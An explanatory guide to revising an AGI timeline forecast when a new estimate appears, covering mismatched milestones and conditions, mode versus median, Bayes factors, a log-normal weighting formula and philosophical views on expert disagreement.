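# How to update an AGI timeline forecast when a detailed new estimate is published

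## What a timeline distribution says, and when two of them can be compared

An AGI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI here means an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, though almost everyone who publishes a forecast uses their own definition. Governments, companies and individuals plan around these estimates, which have changed a lot. On Metaculus, a website that combines its members' forecasts, the median date for AGI was 50 years away in 2020. By February 2026 the median was 2033, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

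Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and a research group then publishes a detailed report that puts the chance at 60%. The forecaster should usually move part of the way, because staying at 15% would treat the report as worthless, and moving to 60% would treat whatever the 15% was based on as worthless. Before deciding how far to move, though, the forecaster has to check that both numbers are answers to the same question. Often they aren't, and restating one number in the terms of the other then removes some of the disagreement, sometimes most of it.

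### Curves, odds and evidence

A figure like 15% by 2030 is one point on a curve called the cumulative distribution, which gives the probability that the milestone, the exact event being forecast, has happened by each date. Suppose the forecaster's curve is at 15% at the end of 2030, 25% in 2035, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2100. The median is the date at which the curve reaches 50%, which here is 2047. Other percentiles work the same way, so the 25th percentile is 2035. The curve never falls, but it doesn't have to reach 100%. This forecaster leaves a 20% chance that AGI comes after 2100 or never.

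AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, collects points on the curve in two ways. It uses a "fixed-years framing", in which respondents give a probability for a stated year, and a "fixed-probabilities framing", in which they give a year for a stated probability.

For weighing evidence, odds are handier than probabilities. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 15% chance corresponds to odds of 0.15/0.85, about 0.18, and a 60% chance to odds of 1.5. Bayes' rule then fits on one line:

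posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The prior is what the forecaster believed before the new evidence, and the posterior is what they believe after it. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Say the forecaster thinks a report as bullish as this one had a 40% chance of appearing if AGI will arrive by 2030, and a 20% chance if it won't, since enthusiastic research groups would exist either way. The Bayes factor is then 2. The forecaster's prior of 15% is equivalent to odds of 0.176, which double to 0.353. That gives a posterior of 0.353/1.353, or 26%, well short of the report's 60%. Reaching 60% on this evidence alone would take a Bayes factor of 8.5.

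Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In natural logarithms, the log-odds of 15% are −1.73 and those of 60% are +0.41. A Bayes factor of 2 adds 0.69, which moves the forecaster from 15% to 26%. Another piece of evidence of the same strength, if independent of the report, adds another 0.69 and brings the forecaster to 41%. Log-odds are also the easiest scale for discussing the weight of a report, meaning the share of the distance from the prior to the new estimate that the forecaster moves. Going from 15% to 26% covers about a third of the distance to 60% in log-odds but only a quarter in plain probability, so a weight is hard to interpret unless the scale is stated.

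### Where published forecasts come from

Published forecasts are of four broad kinds, which deserve different amounts of trust for reasons that belong to a later section.

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, say a dollar, if an event happens. A price of 30 cents then implies roughly a 30% chance. On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, members instead submit their probabilities and the site combines them. Metaculus's AGI question has drawn nearly 2,000 responses.

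Expert surveys put the same questions to many people with relevant knowledge. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The survey's newest edition analyzes answers from 1,580 respondents, collected in December 2024 but published only in September 2026, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute instead repeatedly surveys a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records on forecasting questions. The panel's latest AGI dates are in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

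An explicit model computes its forecast from written assumptions and parameters, so a reader can change them and run the model again. The best-known maker of such models is the AI Futures Project, a small research group founded by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defends this approach partly on the grounds that readers can see which trends and arguments drive the group's views. The group's newest figures are in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on November 10.

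The remaining forecasts are personal judgements, which can be vague or quite exact. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. This is one blogger's opinion, but it is easier to compare with other forecasts than a chief executive's remark that AGI is "a few years away", because it includes a definition and three percentiles.

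The latest figures found for four of these sources look like this:

| Source | When people gave the forecast | Milestone | Forecast | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, via 80,000 Hours | February 2026 | AGI on a four-part test that includes robotics | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | None reported |
| LEAP experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April 20 to May 11, 2026 | Most panelists agree that a commercial AI system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 | That it happens before 2100, which the median expert thinks 80% likely |
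| LEAP superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | April 20 to May 11, 2026 | Same as the LEAP experts | 50% by 2047 | Same, also 80% likely |
| AI Impacts survey, via Portfolio | December 2024 (published September 2026) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 | Science continues undisrupted (wording of the 2023 edition) |
| AI Impacts survey, via Portfolio | December 2024 (published September 2026) | Every occupation is automatable | 50% by 2098 | None reported |
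| AI Futures Project, Lifland and colleagues | November 10, 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI | "Likely" in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, Lifland and colleagues | November 10, 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: able to automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028, depending on the author | Development as fast as technically feasible, the group's rule since August 2026 |

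The years in the table range from 2027 to 2098. Some of that spread reflects real disagreement among experts, but a good part of it comes from differences in the milestones and conditions, because hardly any two rows are forecasts of the same thing.

### When the milestones differ

The most striking gap in the table is between two 50% dates from the same AI Impacts survey. The new edition gives 2042 for high-level machine intelligence, defined as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It gives 2098 for full automation of labour, the point at which machines could be built to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The two dates are 56 years apart, more than twice the distance between the AI Futures Project's 2027 and the LEAP experts' 2050.

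Taken literally, the forecasts for tasks and occupations are in the wrong order. 80,000 Hours point out that occupations are bundles of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should also beat them at every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. They suggest that respondents may have imagined a world in which AI is better at everything but people still hold a few jobs, such as the priesthood. If so, respondents were answering a question about who will be employed, while the definition concerns only which machines "could be built". 80,000 Hours also suggest that respondents were not thinking very carefully. Portfolio reports that the survey team find the size of the gap unclear and think that differences in definition and question format may explain part of it. The gap appears in more than one edition of the survey. In 2023, researchers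 gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047, but only a 20% chance of automating all occupations by 2079.

With two such estimates, it makes more sense for a forecaster to use the one whose wording is closer to their own milestone than to average them, because the midpoint, 2070, is not a date for any particular milestone. The forecaster should also remember that the change in wording moved the answer by half a century, when it should have made no difference or a small one in the other direction. Either date quoted alone, 2042 or 2098, reflects the choice of question as well as the researchers' opinion.

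Most differences between milestones are easier to explain than this one. Experts in the same LEAP survey gave forecasts for AGI and for a benchmark from METR, an organisation that measures how long a software task (in human working time) AI systems can complete. The median expert gave even odds that some model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of eight hours or more by 2030, and even odds of AGI by 2050. These answers, given by the same people in the same few weeks, are consistent because software tasks are a small part of what professionals do.

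The AI Futures Project uses a series of such milestones. The lowest one relevant here is the Automated Coder, which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) places at the point where an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The Superhuman AI Researcher and then Top-Expert-Dominating AI come after it, and only the last of these three resembles what most people mean by AGI. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* gives a longer list of what people mean by "timelines", including the date of some impact on the physical world and the date after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. A headline that AI researchers "expect it in 2027" could refer to any of these.

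The date when AI can do a job can also differ from the date when it is used to do it. Scott Alexander gives even odds that AI will take at least ten years to go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to actually doing half of them. So an economist who forecasts mass automation of office work for the 2040s and an engineer who forecasts AGI for 2034 could hold the same view of the technology.

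Sometimes a forecaster can't tell whether to move a date earlier or later to fit a different definition of AGI. 80,000 Hours argues that the Metaculus definition is too strict because it requires general robotic abilities, and robotics lags behind, but also too loose because it doesn't require working independently over long periods or having new scientific insights. A system could meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs. So a forecaster interested in remote work doesn't know whether to add years to the Metaculus date of 2033 or subtract them.

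The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and 22.3% answered that AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a broad range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. The poll is small, but it would still be odd to average "already here" with the LEAP experts' 2050 as though both groups had the same milestone in mind.

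A forecaster can always use the order of the milestones, without any modelling. If B cannot arrive before A, then the probability of B by any date is at most the probability of A by that date. So if a report gives a 50% probability of an automated coder by the end of 2027, the probability it gives any later milestone by then can be at most 50%. The forecaster has to judge separately how far below 50% the later milestone should be.

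The tidiest way to avoid these problems is to define the milestone before giving it a probability. For example, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had predicted "powerful AI" by about early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* first defines that phrase clearly enough for events to show whether the prediction was right, then puts its probability at around 6%. Without that definition, the 6% and Anthropic's confident prediction might have referred to different kinds of AI.

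### When the conditions differ

A conditional forecast gives the probability of the milestone on the assumption that something else is true. People often leave out the assumption when they quote the forecast. The AI Futures Project makes a large one. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that from August 2026 the group's forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, for example with no government intervening to slow it down. They admit that they had not been clear about this before. Their supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but in practice they had not thought much about the matter, and some of them were assuming there would be none. So the conditions may not match even between the group's April and November forecasts, which come from the same people and concern the same milestone.

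The difference between forecasting AGI "as fast as feasible" and forecasting "what will actually happen" matters more as a slowdown becomes more likely. The two forecasts were nearly the same when no one influential was proposing to slow AI down. A forecaster who thinks there is a one-in-four chance of a serious slowdown has to treat them separately, and the worked example below shows how much they differ.

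The condition in the LEAP survey is easier to overlook because it looks like a technicality. Experts gave a median of 2050 for AGI *if* most panelists agree before 2100 that it exists, and an 80% chance that they will. If we treat these medians as one person's answers, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 80% of 50%, or 40%. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional median is about midway between 2050 and 2065, or around 2057. Comparing the published 2050 with a median that already includes the chance that AGI never arrives therefore makes the panel look about seven years more bullish than it is.

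The phrase "agree that it exists" also adds a small condition. A system might meet the definition for some time before a majority of the panel accepted that it did, given that a fifth of the Cybernews respondents and most LEAP experts would presumably disagree about today's systems. This lag is hard to estimate, though a year or two seems a reasonable guess. That hardly matters against a median in the 2050s, but it could matter a good deal to a forecaster whose probabilities are concentrated in the next five years.

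### When the statistics differ

The best-known confusion in this field concerns the title of AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI systems learn to code well enough during 2027 to speed up AI research, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. The year in the title was closer to the single most likely year, but many readers took it as the authors' central estimate.

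The most likely year is the mode of a distribution, and it can be well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 16% chance of arriving in 2027, 14% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 9% in 2030, with the other half of the probability spread thinly over all later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is the end of 2030, and the chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2027, the "predicted" year, is 16%. Timeline distributions commonly have this lopsided shape because there is a limit to how soon AGI can arrive, but it could arrive arbitrarily late.

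When Kokotajlo started on the first draft of *AI 2027* in January 2024, his median for AGI was 2027. By publication it had moved to 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's median was 2031. Astral Codex Ten's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", which was accurate but was always going to get less attention than the title.

When the group released a new model around the turn of 2026, newspapers reported that it had pushed back its date for the end of the world. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* is typical. It reports that autonomous coding is now likely in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027", which compares a new central estimate with an old mode. Newspapers made this comparison even though the Guardian's story, judging by a Romanian retelling in Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu,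 AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, did mention that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that other members of the team had expected later dates.

The AI Futures Project replied with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), which distinguishes the modal year, the median, and the "arrival date with median parameters". The last is the date the model produces when its user sets every parameter to its median value and runs it once. It can differ considerably from the median of many simulated runs. For example, if a milestone needs two pieces of work, done side by side, and each has even odds of being finished within four years, a single run with median values gives four years. But if the two are independent, the chance that both are finished by then is only 25%, so the true median is later.

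Several newspapers had compared the old mode with this single-run figure. They also mistook results from Lifland's parameters, which the project's website displayed by default at the time, for Kokotajlo's. A like-for-like comparison uses each author's median for AGI. Kokotajlo's moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. If a year given without a month is counted as its midpoint, as the group does, those are shifts of about two and a half and three and a half years. The newspapers had the direction right, since both authors now expected AGI later, but a reader who relied on the headlines to revise their own forecast would have changed it by the wrong amount.

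The same post also gives Lifland's all-things-considered forecast, which is his final view after allowing for whatever the model leaves out. It had the Automated Coder arriving about a year and a half later than the model did, but Top-Expert-Dominating AI about a year and a half earlier. Whether to quote a model's forecast or the forecaster's own depends on the purpose, but a comparison should use the same kind on both sides.

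A percentage in a forecast may be a predicted share of a panel rather than a probability. Some LEAP questions ask panelists to predict what the panel will say in future. The Forecasting Research Institute's report at first presented one of the results as a 23% chance of a "rapid" AI progress scenario by 2030. In fact, the average expert predicted that 23% of panelists will say in 2030 that the world most resembles the rapid scenario. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, a critic who writes as titotal helped to get this corrected. If an expert were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, they would put the chance of a majority choosing it at zero. The LEAP question about AGI does not have this problem, since it asks for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree.

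### A conversion, worked through

Suppose the forecaster with 15% on AGI by the end of 2030 reads a report about an earlier milestone, the automated coder. Assuming nobody deliberately slows AI development down, the report gives this milestone a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 20% in 2028 to 2030, and 30% later. The report's total of 70% by the end of 2030 can't be compared directly with the forecaster's 15%, because it is for an earlier milestone and assumes no deliberate slowdown. The 55-point difference therefore doesn't measure how far out of line the forecaster is.

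To convert, the forecaster asks how likely AGI by the end of 2030 would be in each of the three cases. If the automated coder arrives by the end of 2027, there are at least three years left for the remaining steps, and they say 70%. If it arrives in 2028 to 2030 there is less time, and they say 35%. If it arrives after 2030 they say 0%, on the view that AI will hardly master most cognitive work before it masters coding. Then:

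0.50 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.35 + 0.30 × 0 = 0.42

That is 42% for AGI by the end of 2030, still assuming no slowdown. The forecaster's own 15% contains no such assumption. Say they think there is a 75% chance that no deliberate slowdown happens, and a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 if one does:

0.75 × 0.42 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.34

Restated as an answer to the forecaster's own question, the report's estimate is 34%. The odds at 70% are about 13 times the odds at the forecaster's 15%, while the odds at 34% are about 3 times as high. Most of the apparent disagreement arose because the report and the forecaster were answering different questions.

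The result depends on the forecaster's inputs, and some of those are uncertain. If the forecaster had said 90% and 50% for the first two cases, the 42% would have been 55%, and the final figure 44%. With 50% and 20%, those two results would have been 29% and 24%. A range of 24% to 44% for the final figure is wide, but all of it is well below 70%.

If the report includes a forecast of how long the steps from automated coder to AGI will take, the forecaster should use it, because the aim at this stage is to find out the report's view. If the forecaster has to supply the 70% and the 35% themselves, the 34% mixes the report's view with their own, and it will be closer to their prior than the report's actual view is. One way to avoid this is to convert in the other direction. The forecaster writes down their own probability of an automated coder by the end of 2027 with no slowdown, and compares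 it with the report's 50%. This leaves the report's number unchanged, but the forecaster has to think about a milestone they may never have considered.

The slowdown calculation also assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whether AI is advancing quickly or slowly, but governments or companies would surely become alarmed mostly when it is advancing quickly. Suppose the chance of a slowdown is 40% in the worlds where AGI would otherwise have arrived by 2030, and 14% in the others. The overall chance is still about 25%, but slowdowns now occur mainly in the worlds that would otherwise have produced AGI by 2030, so the final figure drops from 34% to about 28%. A forecast that assumes full speed describes how fast the technology could advance, and people may be less likely to allow that pace the faster it is.

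## Treating a published estimate as evidence

Once the forecaster's question matches the report's, the forecaster can treat the report's number as an observation. Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, compares other people's opinions to litmus paper. Red litmus paper is evidence of an acid because its colour is a reliable sign of one, and a weather forecaster's prediction of rain is evidence because rain usually follows it. An AGI estimate likewise supports early AGI to the extent that its author would have been less likely to publish it if AGI were far off.

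Morris (1974) formalized this kind of reasoning in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, with a method statisticians call supra-Bayesian. A decision maker first writes down what they know about the expert, then uses Bayes' rule to combine the expert's opinion with their own. Baccelli and Stewart (2023) explain in *Support for Geometric Pooling* that the method is demanding because it requires a prior about the opinions other people might hold as well as a prior about the facts. Genest and Zidek (1986) reviewed the method in *Combining Probability Distributions*, alongside simpler alternatives such as averaging.

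The statistician Dennis Lindley advised anyone who reasons this way never to give a possible outcome a probability of zero. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's advice to the Church of Scotland to remember that it might be wrong. Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so a forecaster who gives AGI before 2030 a probability of zero will stay at zero no matter what report they read.

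An estimate published in 2026 can be evidence about when AGI will arrive because both depend on the state of the world in 2026. If AGI is four years away, today's systems and research results probably look different from how they would if it were thirty years away, and a good author notices the difference.

### What the author would have published anyway

Suppose a forecaster gives a 15% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, and an enthusiast who has argued for short timelines for ten years publishes a report with a median arrival date in that period. The forecaster puts the chance of such a report at 90% if AGI will arrive by the end of 2030 and 80% if it won't. The Bayes factor is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so the forecast rises from 15% to 17%. Now suppose the report comes from someone whose published dates have moved both earlier and later as results came in, and the forecaster puts the same two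 chances at 45% and 5%. The Bayes factor is 9, and the same median raises the forecast from 15% to 61%.

The enthusiast can still be informative if they publish a long timeline. On these figures, they had a 10% chance of doing so if AGI is near and a 20% chance if it isn't. The Bayes factor is therefore one half, which lowers the forecaster's probability that AGI is near from 15% to 8%. An author's change of mind usually deserves more attention than another restatement of the same view.

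*Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) deals with a milder bias, using the example of a fan who is too optimistic about the Los Angeles Clippers, a basketball team. The listener can set a "break-even point" for this fan at, say, 60%. Hearing 60% from him then leaves the listener's own credence unchanged, and hearing 70% raises it less than it would from a neutral observer. A forecaster could do the same with an author who leans towards short AGI timelines, and treat a median of, say, six years from that author as no reason to update.

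Which estimates a forecaster sees depends not only on the authors' leanings but also on who funds reports, which ones are released and which ones get read. A funder who thinks AGI is close may prefer to pay researchers who agree. A group whose model gives a dull answer may not bother to publish it, and if it does, news outlets are less likely to cover it. Each of these filters makes a forecaster more likely to see a short timeline, even if AGI is far off.

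A short estimate can be much weaker evidence if the forecaster heard about it because it was short. Suppose ten groups independently estimate when AGI will arrive, and each has a 40% chance of producing a short estimate if AGI will arrive by 2030 and a 10% chance if it won't. A short estimate from a group the forecaster picked in advance has a Bayes factor of 4, which raises a 15% probability of AGI by 2030 to 41%. If the forecaster instead hears about the forecasts only when at least one is short, the chance of hearing about them is 99% if AGI will arrive by 2030 and 65% if it won't. The Bayes factor is then about 1.5, which raises the probability from 15% to only 21%.

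If the forecaster then finds that the other nine groups all gave longer dates, the ten results together have a Bayes factor of about 0.1, and the 15% falls to 2%. Real groups share data and methods, so ten actual results would be much weaker evidence than this. Even so, a forecaster who has just read a startling estimate would often learn more by spending half an hour looking for less surprising ones than by rereading it.

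### A formula for the weight

Bayes factors suit a yes-or-no question, such as whether AGI arrives by 2030. A whole timeline distribution is easier to update using the natural logarithm of the number of years until AGI arrives. Errors about timelines tend to be proportional, so mistaking 4 years for 8 is about as bad as mistaking 10 for 20, and the two errors are the same size on the logarithmic scale.

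Call the true value on this scale x. The forecaster's prior for x is a normal curve with mean m and standard deviation s. The report's median, also as a logarithm, is y. The forecaster assumes that y equals x plus an error, and that the error follows a normal curve centred on zero with standard deviation e. For each possible x, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability by the probability that the report would have come out at y. Apart from constants, the logarithm of that product is

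−(x − m)²/2s² − (y − x)²/2e²

The product is another normal curve. It peaks where the pull of the prior equals the pull of the report, at (x − m)/s² = (y − x)/e². Solving for x gives

new mean = m + w(y − m), where w = s²/(s² + e²)

The weight on the report, w, is the prior variance, s², divided by the sum of s² and the report's error variance. The new variance is s²(1 − w), which is always smaller than s². This update is a special case of a result in *Combining Expert Judgments*, which builds on Morris's framework. The paper proves that a decision maker should multiply their own prior by a calibrated expert's distribution, then rescale the product so that it adds up to one.

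Take a forecaster whose median is 12 years and whose spread, s, is 0.9. They think there are about two chances in three that AGI is between 5 and 30 years away. A report comes out with a median of 4 years, and the forecaster gives it an error spread, e, of 1.2, which means that about two reports in three of this kind should fall within a factor of 3.3 of the truth. Then:

w = 0.81/(0.81 + 1.44) = 0.36

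new mean = 2.485 − 0.36 × (2.485 − 1.386) = 2.089

Converted back from logarithms, the new median is about 8 years. Counting from the end of 2026, the forecaster's median moves from the end of 2038 to the beginning of 2035. The plain average of 12 and 4 is also 8, but only by coincidence. A forecaster with the same spread and a median of 40 years would move to about 17 years, while the plain average would be 22.

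The forecaster's spread falls from 0.9 to 0.72, so the chance of AGI within four years rises only from 11% to 16%, although the median has moved by four years. The chance that AGI is more than 30 years away falls from 15% to 3%. Some forecasters will feel that one report shouldn't change the far end of their distribution so much, and they may well be right. The normal curve treats very large errors as rare, and it narrows the forecaster's distribution by the same amount however surprising the report is. An error curve with fatter tails better suits a forecaster who thinks such reports are sometimes wildly wrong, because it gives a report less weight the further it is from the prior.

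The assumed error makes a big difference to the result. For the same forecaster and the same 4-year report:

| Error spread of the report | Two reports in three fall within this factor of the truth | Weight on the report | New median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.90 | 4.5 years |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.69 | 5.6 years |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 6.9 years |
| 1.2 | 3.3 | 0.36 | 8.1 years |
| 1.8 | 6.0 | 0.20 | 9.6 years |
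| 2.4 | 11 | 0.12 | 10.5 years |

The formula also assumes that the errors average zero. If authors of this kind usually publish estimates of about half the true time, the forecaster should double the report's median to 8 years before using it. This raises the forecaster's new median from 8.1 to 10.4 years, a bigger difference than changing the error spread between 1.2 and 1.8 makes, so bias deserves at least as much thought as spread.

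A second report with the same median and error spread would get a weight of 0.26 and bring the forecaster's median to 6.7 years. The weight is lower this time because the forecaster is now less uncertain. These figures hold only if the two reports' errors are independent, which is rarely true of two AGI forecasts. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* extends the normal model to sources whose errors are related.

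### Where an error estimate could come from

An author's forecasting record is a natural guide to how much weight an estimate deserves, but nobody has a record of predicting AGI, because on most definitions it hasn't arrived. An author may have a record on nearer milestones, such as the year in which some system reaches a given benchmark score. That record is informative, but it probably overstates the author's skill at forecasting AGI, since forecasts two years ahead are easier to get right.

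Disagreement among forecasters gives another estimate of the error in a single report, because when people predict different dates for the same event, at least some of them must be wrong. The Metaculus, AI Impacts and LEAP medians of 2033, 2042 and 2050 are about 7, 16 and 24 years from the end of 2026, and the standard deviation of the logarithms of those intervals is about 0.6. Some of this spread arises because the forecasts use different milestones, which would make 0.6 too high. But each median combines many people's answers, and the figure leaves out any mistake that all three groups make. For a single report, 0.6 is therefore more likely to be too low.

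Authors' revisions also help in choosing the error spread for a published estimate. Measured from April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from about 3.2 years away to about 5.7 over nine months, a change of about 0.6 in natural logarithms. An error spread much smaller than that would mean trusting the first estimate more than Kokotajlo himself did nine months later.

The report's own error bars usually give only the minimum uncertainty, because they leave out the possibility that the whole model is wrong. Doubling a starting value of 0.6 to allow for shared mistakes and model error gives the 1.2 used in the example. The doubling is a judgement, and someone else could defend 0.9 or 1.8.

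### Deferring to a number and learning the reasons

So far the forecaster has used only the report's median and some knowledge of its author. A detailed report also contains the reasons for its estimate, and reading them changes how much weight the forecaster should give to who wrote it.

*Updating on the evidence of others* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2024) borrows the philosopher Ned Hall's distinction between database experts, who have facts you lack, and analyst experts, who are better than you at seeing what the facts mean. An AGI report's author may be both. Once the facts are in the report and you have absorbed them, the author's database expertise loses its value, but their analyst expertise keeps some of its value because you may still interpret the facts less well than they do.

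Weatherson (2024), in *Mixing Expert Opinion*, takes as a guiding principle that someone who defers to an expert should aim to update on the evidence the expert had. On that view, the published number stands in for evidence the reader hasn't seen, and once the reader has seen that evidence, they should mostly stop using the number.

Suppose the forecaster with 15% hears the headline first and gives it a Bayes factor of 4, assuming that this author must have good evidence. They go to 41%. Then they read the report, find that the case rests on one trend in benchmark scores, and decide that the trend by itself has a Bayes factor of 3. The careful author's agreement with their reading of the trend might add a factor of 1.2. The combined factor is 3.6, which takes the original 15% to 39%, slightly below their estimate after the headline. Multiplying the 4 by the 3 would be a mistake, because it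 would count the trend twice and give 68%. Careful reading could also have taken the forecaster much lower, if the evidence had turned out to be thin or they had already used it in their prior.

The authority of a published estimate still counts for something after a forecaster has checked the argument behind it. Kelly describes a mathematician who correctly proves a conjecture and becomes practically certain of it. Her colleagues then examine the proof independently, and all of them declare it unsound. Kelly holds that she should now be less confident, even though the proof is sound. A forecaster who has checked a report's model and found no error has weaker grounds for confidence than that mathematician, since an argument about AGI is never a proof.

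Complete deference is also right in some cases. Easwaran and colleagues imagine two people who share all their information and agree on a probability. One then collects more evidence while the other stays at home. When the first returns with a new probability, the other should adopt it. An AI company employee who has seen unreleased results might be in this position relative to an outsider who used to agree with them. The outsider still has to allow for what the employee would have published anyway.

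### What philosophers say about disagreement

Philosophers have mostly discussed a simpler case, in which two peers with the same evidence and equal skill reach different conclusions. On the equal weight view, each should count the other's opinion as much as their own. If one peer is at 80% and the other at 20%, both should move to 50%. Kelly names Adam Elga as an explicit defender of the view and describes David Christensen as sympathetic to splitting the difference. The weight formula gives a report equal weight when its error spread matches the forecaster's own spread of 0.9. The forecaster then moves halfway to the report's estimate on a log scale, from 12 years to 6.9.

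Kelly objects that giving peers' estimates equal weight ignores what the evidence supports. Suppose the evidence supports 20%, and one peer reads it correctly while the other badly overestimates. The rule still requires both to move by the same amount. Kelly also gives a worse case, in which the evidence supports 30% but both peers misread it, one arriving at 70% and the other at 90%. Under the rule, they split the difference and are now reasonable in believing 80%, although neither was reasonable before. This could plausibly happen among AGI forecasters who read the same charts and each other's posts.

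Kelly proposes the total evidence view instead of equal weight. On this view, what people should believe after comparing notes depends on all the evidence they then have, including the original evidence and how each of them responded to it. This fits well with the Bayesian treatment, which also conditions on both. The view is hard to apply in practice because a peer who misread the evidence usually feels as sure as one who read it correctly, and so can't directly follow the advice to move less if they were right. Before averaging anything, the forecaster can go back to the evidence and look for the particular assumption that makes the two estimates differ.

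Easwaran and colleagues reject averaging for a different reason: it can never make anyone more confident than the most confident person in the group. In an example they take from Christensen, a doctor who is 97% confident in a dosage asks an equally qualified colleague, who has worked it out independently and is 96% confident. Averaging would lower the first doctor's confidence to 96.5%, but surely it should go up. Their own rule, Upco, multiplies the odds. Odds of about 32 to 1 and 24 to 1 multiply to nearly 780 to 1, so both doctors end up more than 99.8% confident, an effect they call synergy.

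Multiplying people's probability distributions makes sense when they hold separate evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg illustrate this with two people who each flip the same coin 20 times in private. One gets 5 heads and the other gets 15. Averaging their distributions for the coin's bias produces two humps, which suggests that the coin favours one side or the other. Multiplying them produces a single hump around one half, which is what someone who had seen all 40 flips would believe.

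Upco goes badly wrong, though, when it is applied carelessly to AGI dates. Its basic form uses 50% as the break-even point, so any figure below 50% counts as evidence against. For the forecaster at 15% and the report that came to 34% when restated in the forecaster's terms, multiplying the odds gives 8%, so a report more bullish than the forecaster would make them less bullish. Easwaran and colleagues solve the general problem by moving the break-even point. In Southern California, for example, where it is sunny 80% of the time, a friend who gives an 80% chance of sun has told you nothing new. The main difficulty for the forecaster is therefore deciding what probability the author would have given before seeing any particular evidence. If it was 15%, like the forecaster's own, the combined probability is 34%. If it was 5%, the report reflects strong new evidence, and combining it with the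 forecaster's own evidence gives 63%.

Synergy is also weaker when people have looked at the same data. Easwaran and colleagues describe two meteorologists who each give rain a 55% chance. Each is 75% confident that their shared data support a 60% chance of rain and 25% confident that the data support 40%. Learning that they agree makes them 90% confident in the 60% reading, but raises their probability of rain only to 58%, and further agreement could never raise it above 60%. Most agreement between AGI forecasters is probably of this kind. It offers some reassurance that they have read the public evidence correctly, but the evidence itself may not settle much.

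The weight formula allows for synergy by making the combined forecast narrower than either estimate alone. If the 12-year forecaster reads a report that also has a median of 12 years, with the error spread still at 1.2, the forecaster's median stays at 12, but the probability that AGI is between about 5 and 30 years away rises from 68% to 79%.

### The likelihoods are guesses

An obvious objection to updating this way is that nobody knows the probabilities it requires. It is hard to say, for example, whether the chance of the enthusiast's report if AGI is far off was 80% or 60%. Easwaran and colleagues accept Bayes' rule as the correct standard but raise the same objection. They point out that if you have just met a professor from a distant university, you can't already have had probabilities for what she would think. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example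 of a patient who takes five medical tests for one disease. The patient could combine the results correctly if they knew how the tests' errors were related, but in practice they may not know this.

Simpler rules have the same problem. Morris later derived a multiplicative rule so that decision makers wouldn't have to assess a complicated likelihood function. *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* argues that to use the rule properly, the decision maker has to calibrate the expert, and that proper calibration requires the same assessment.

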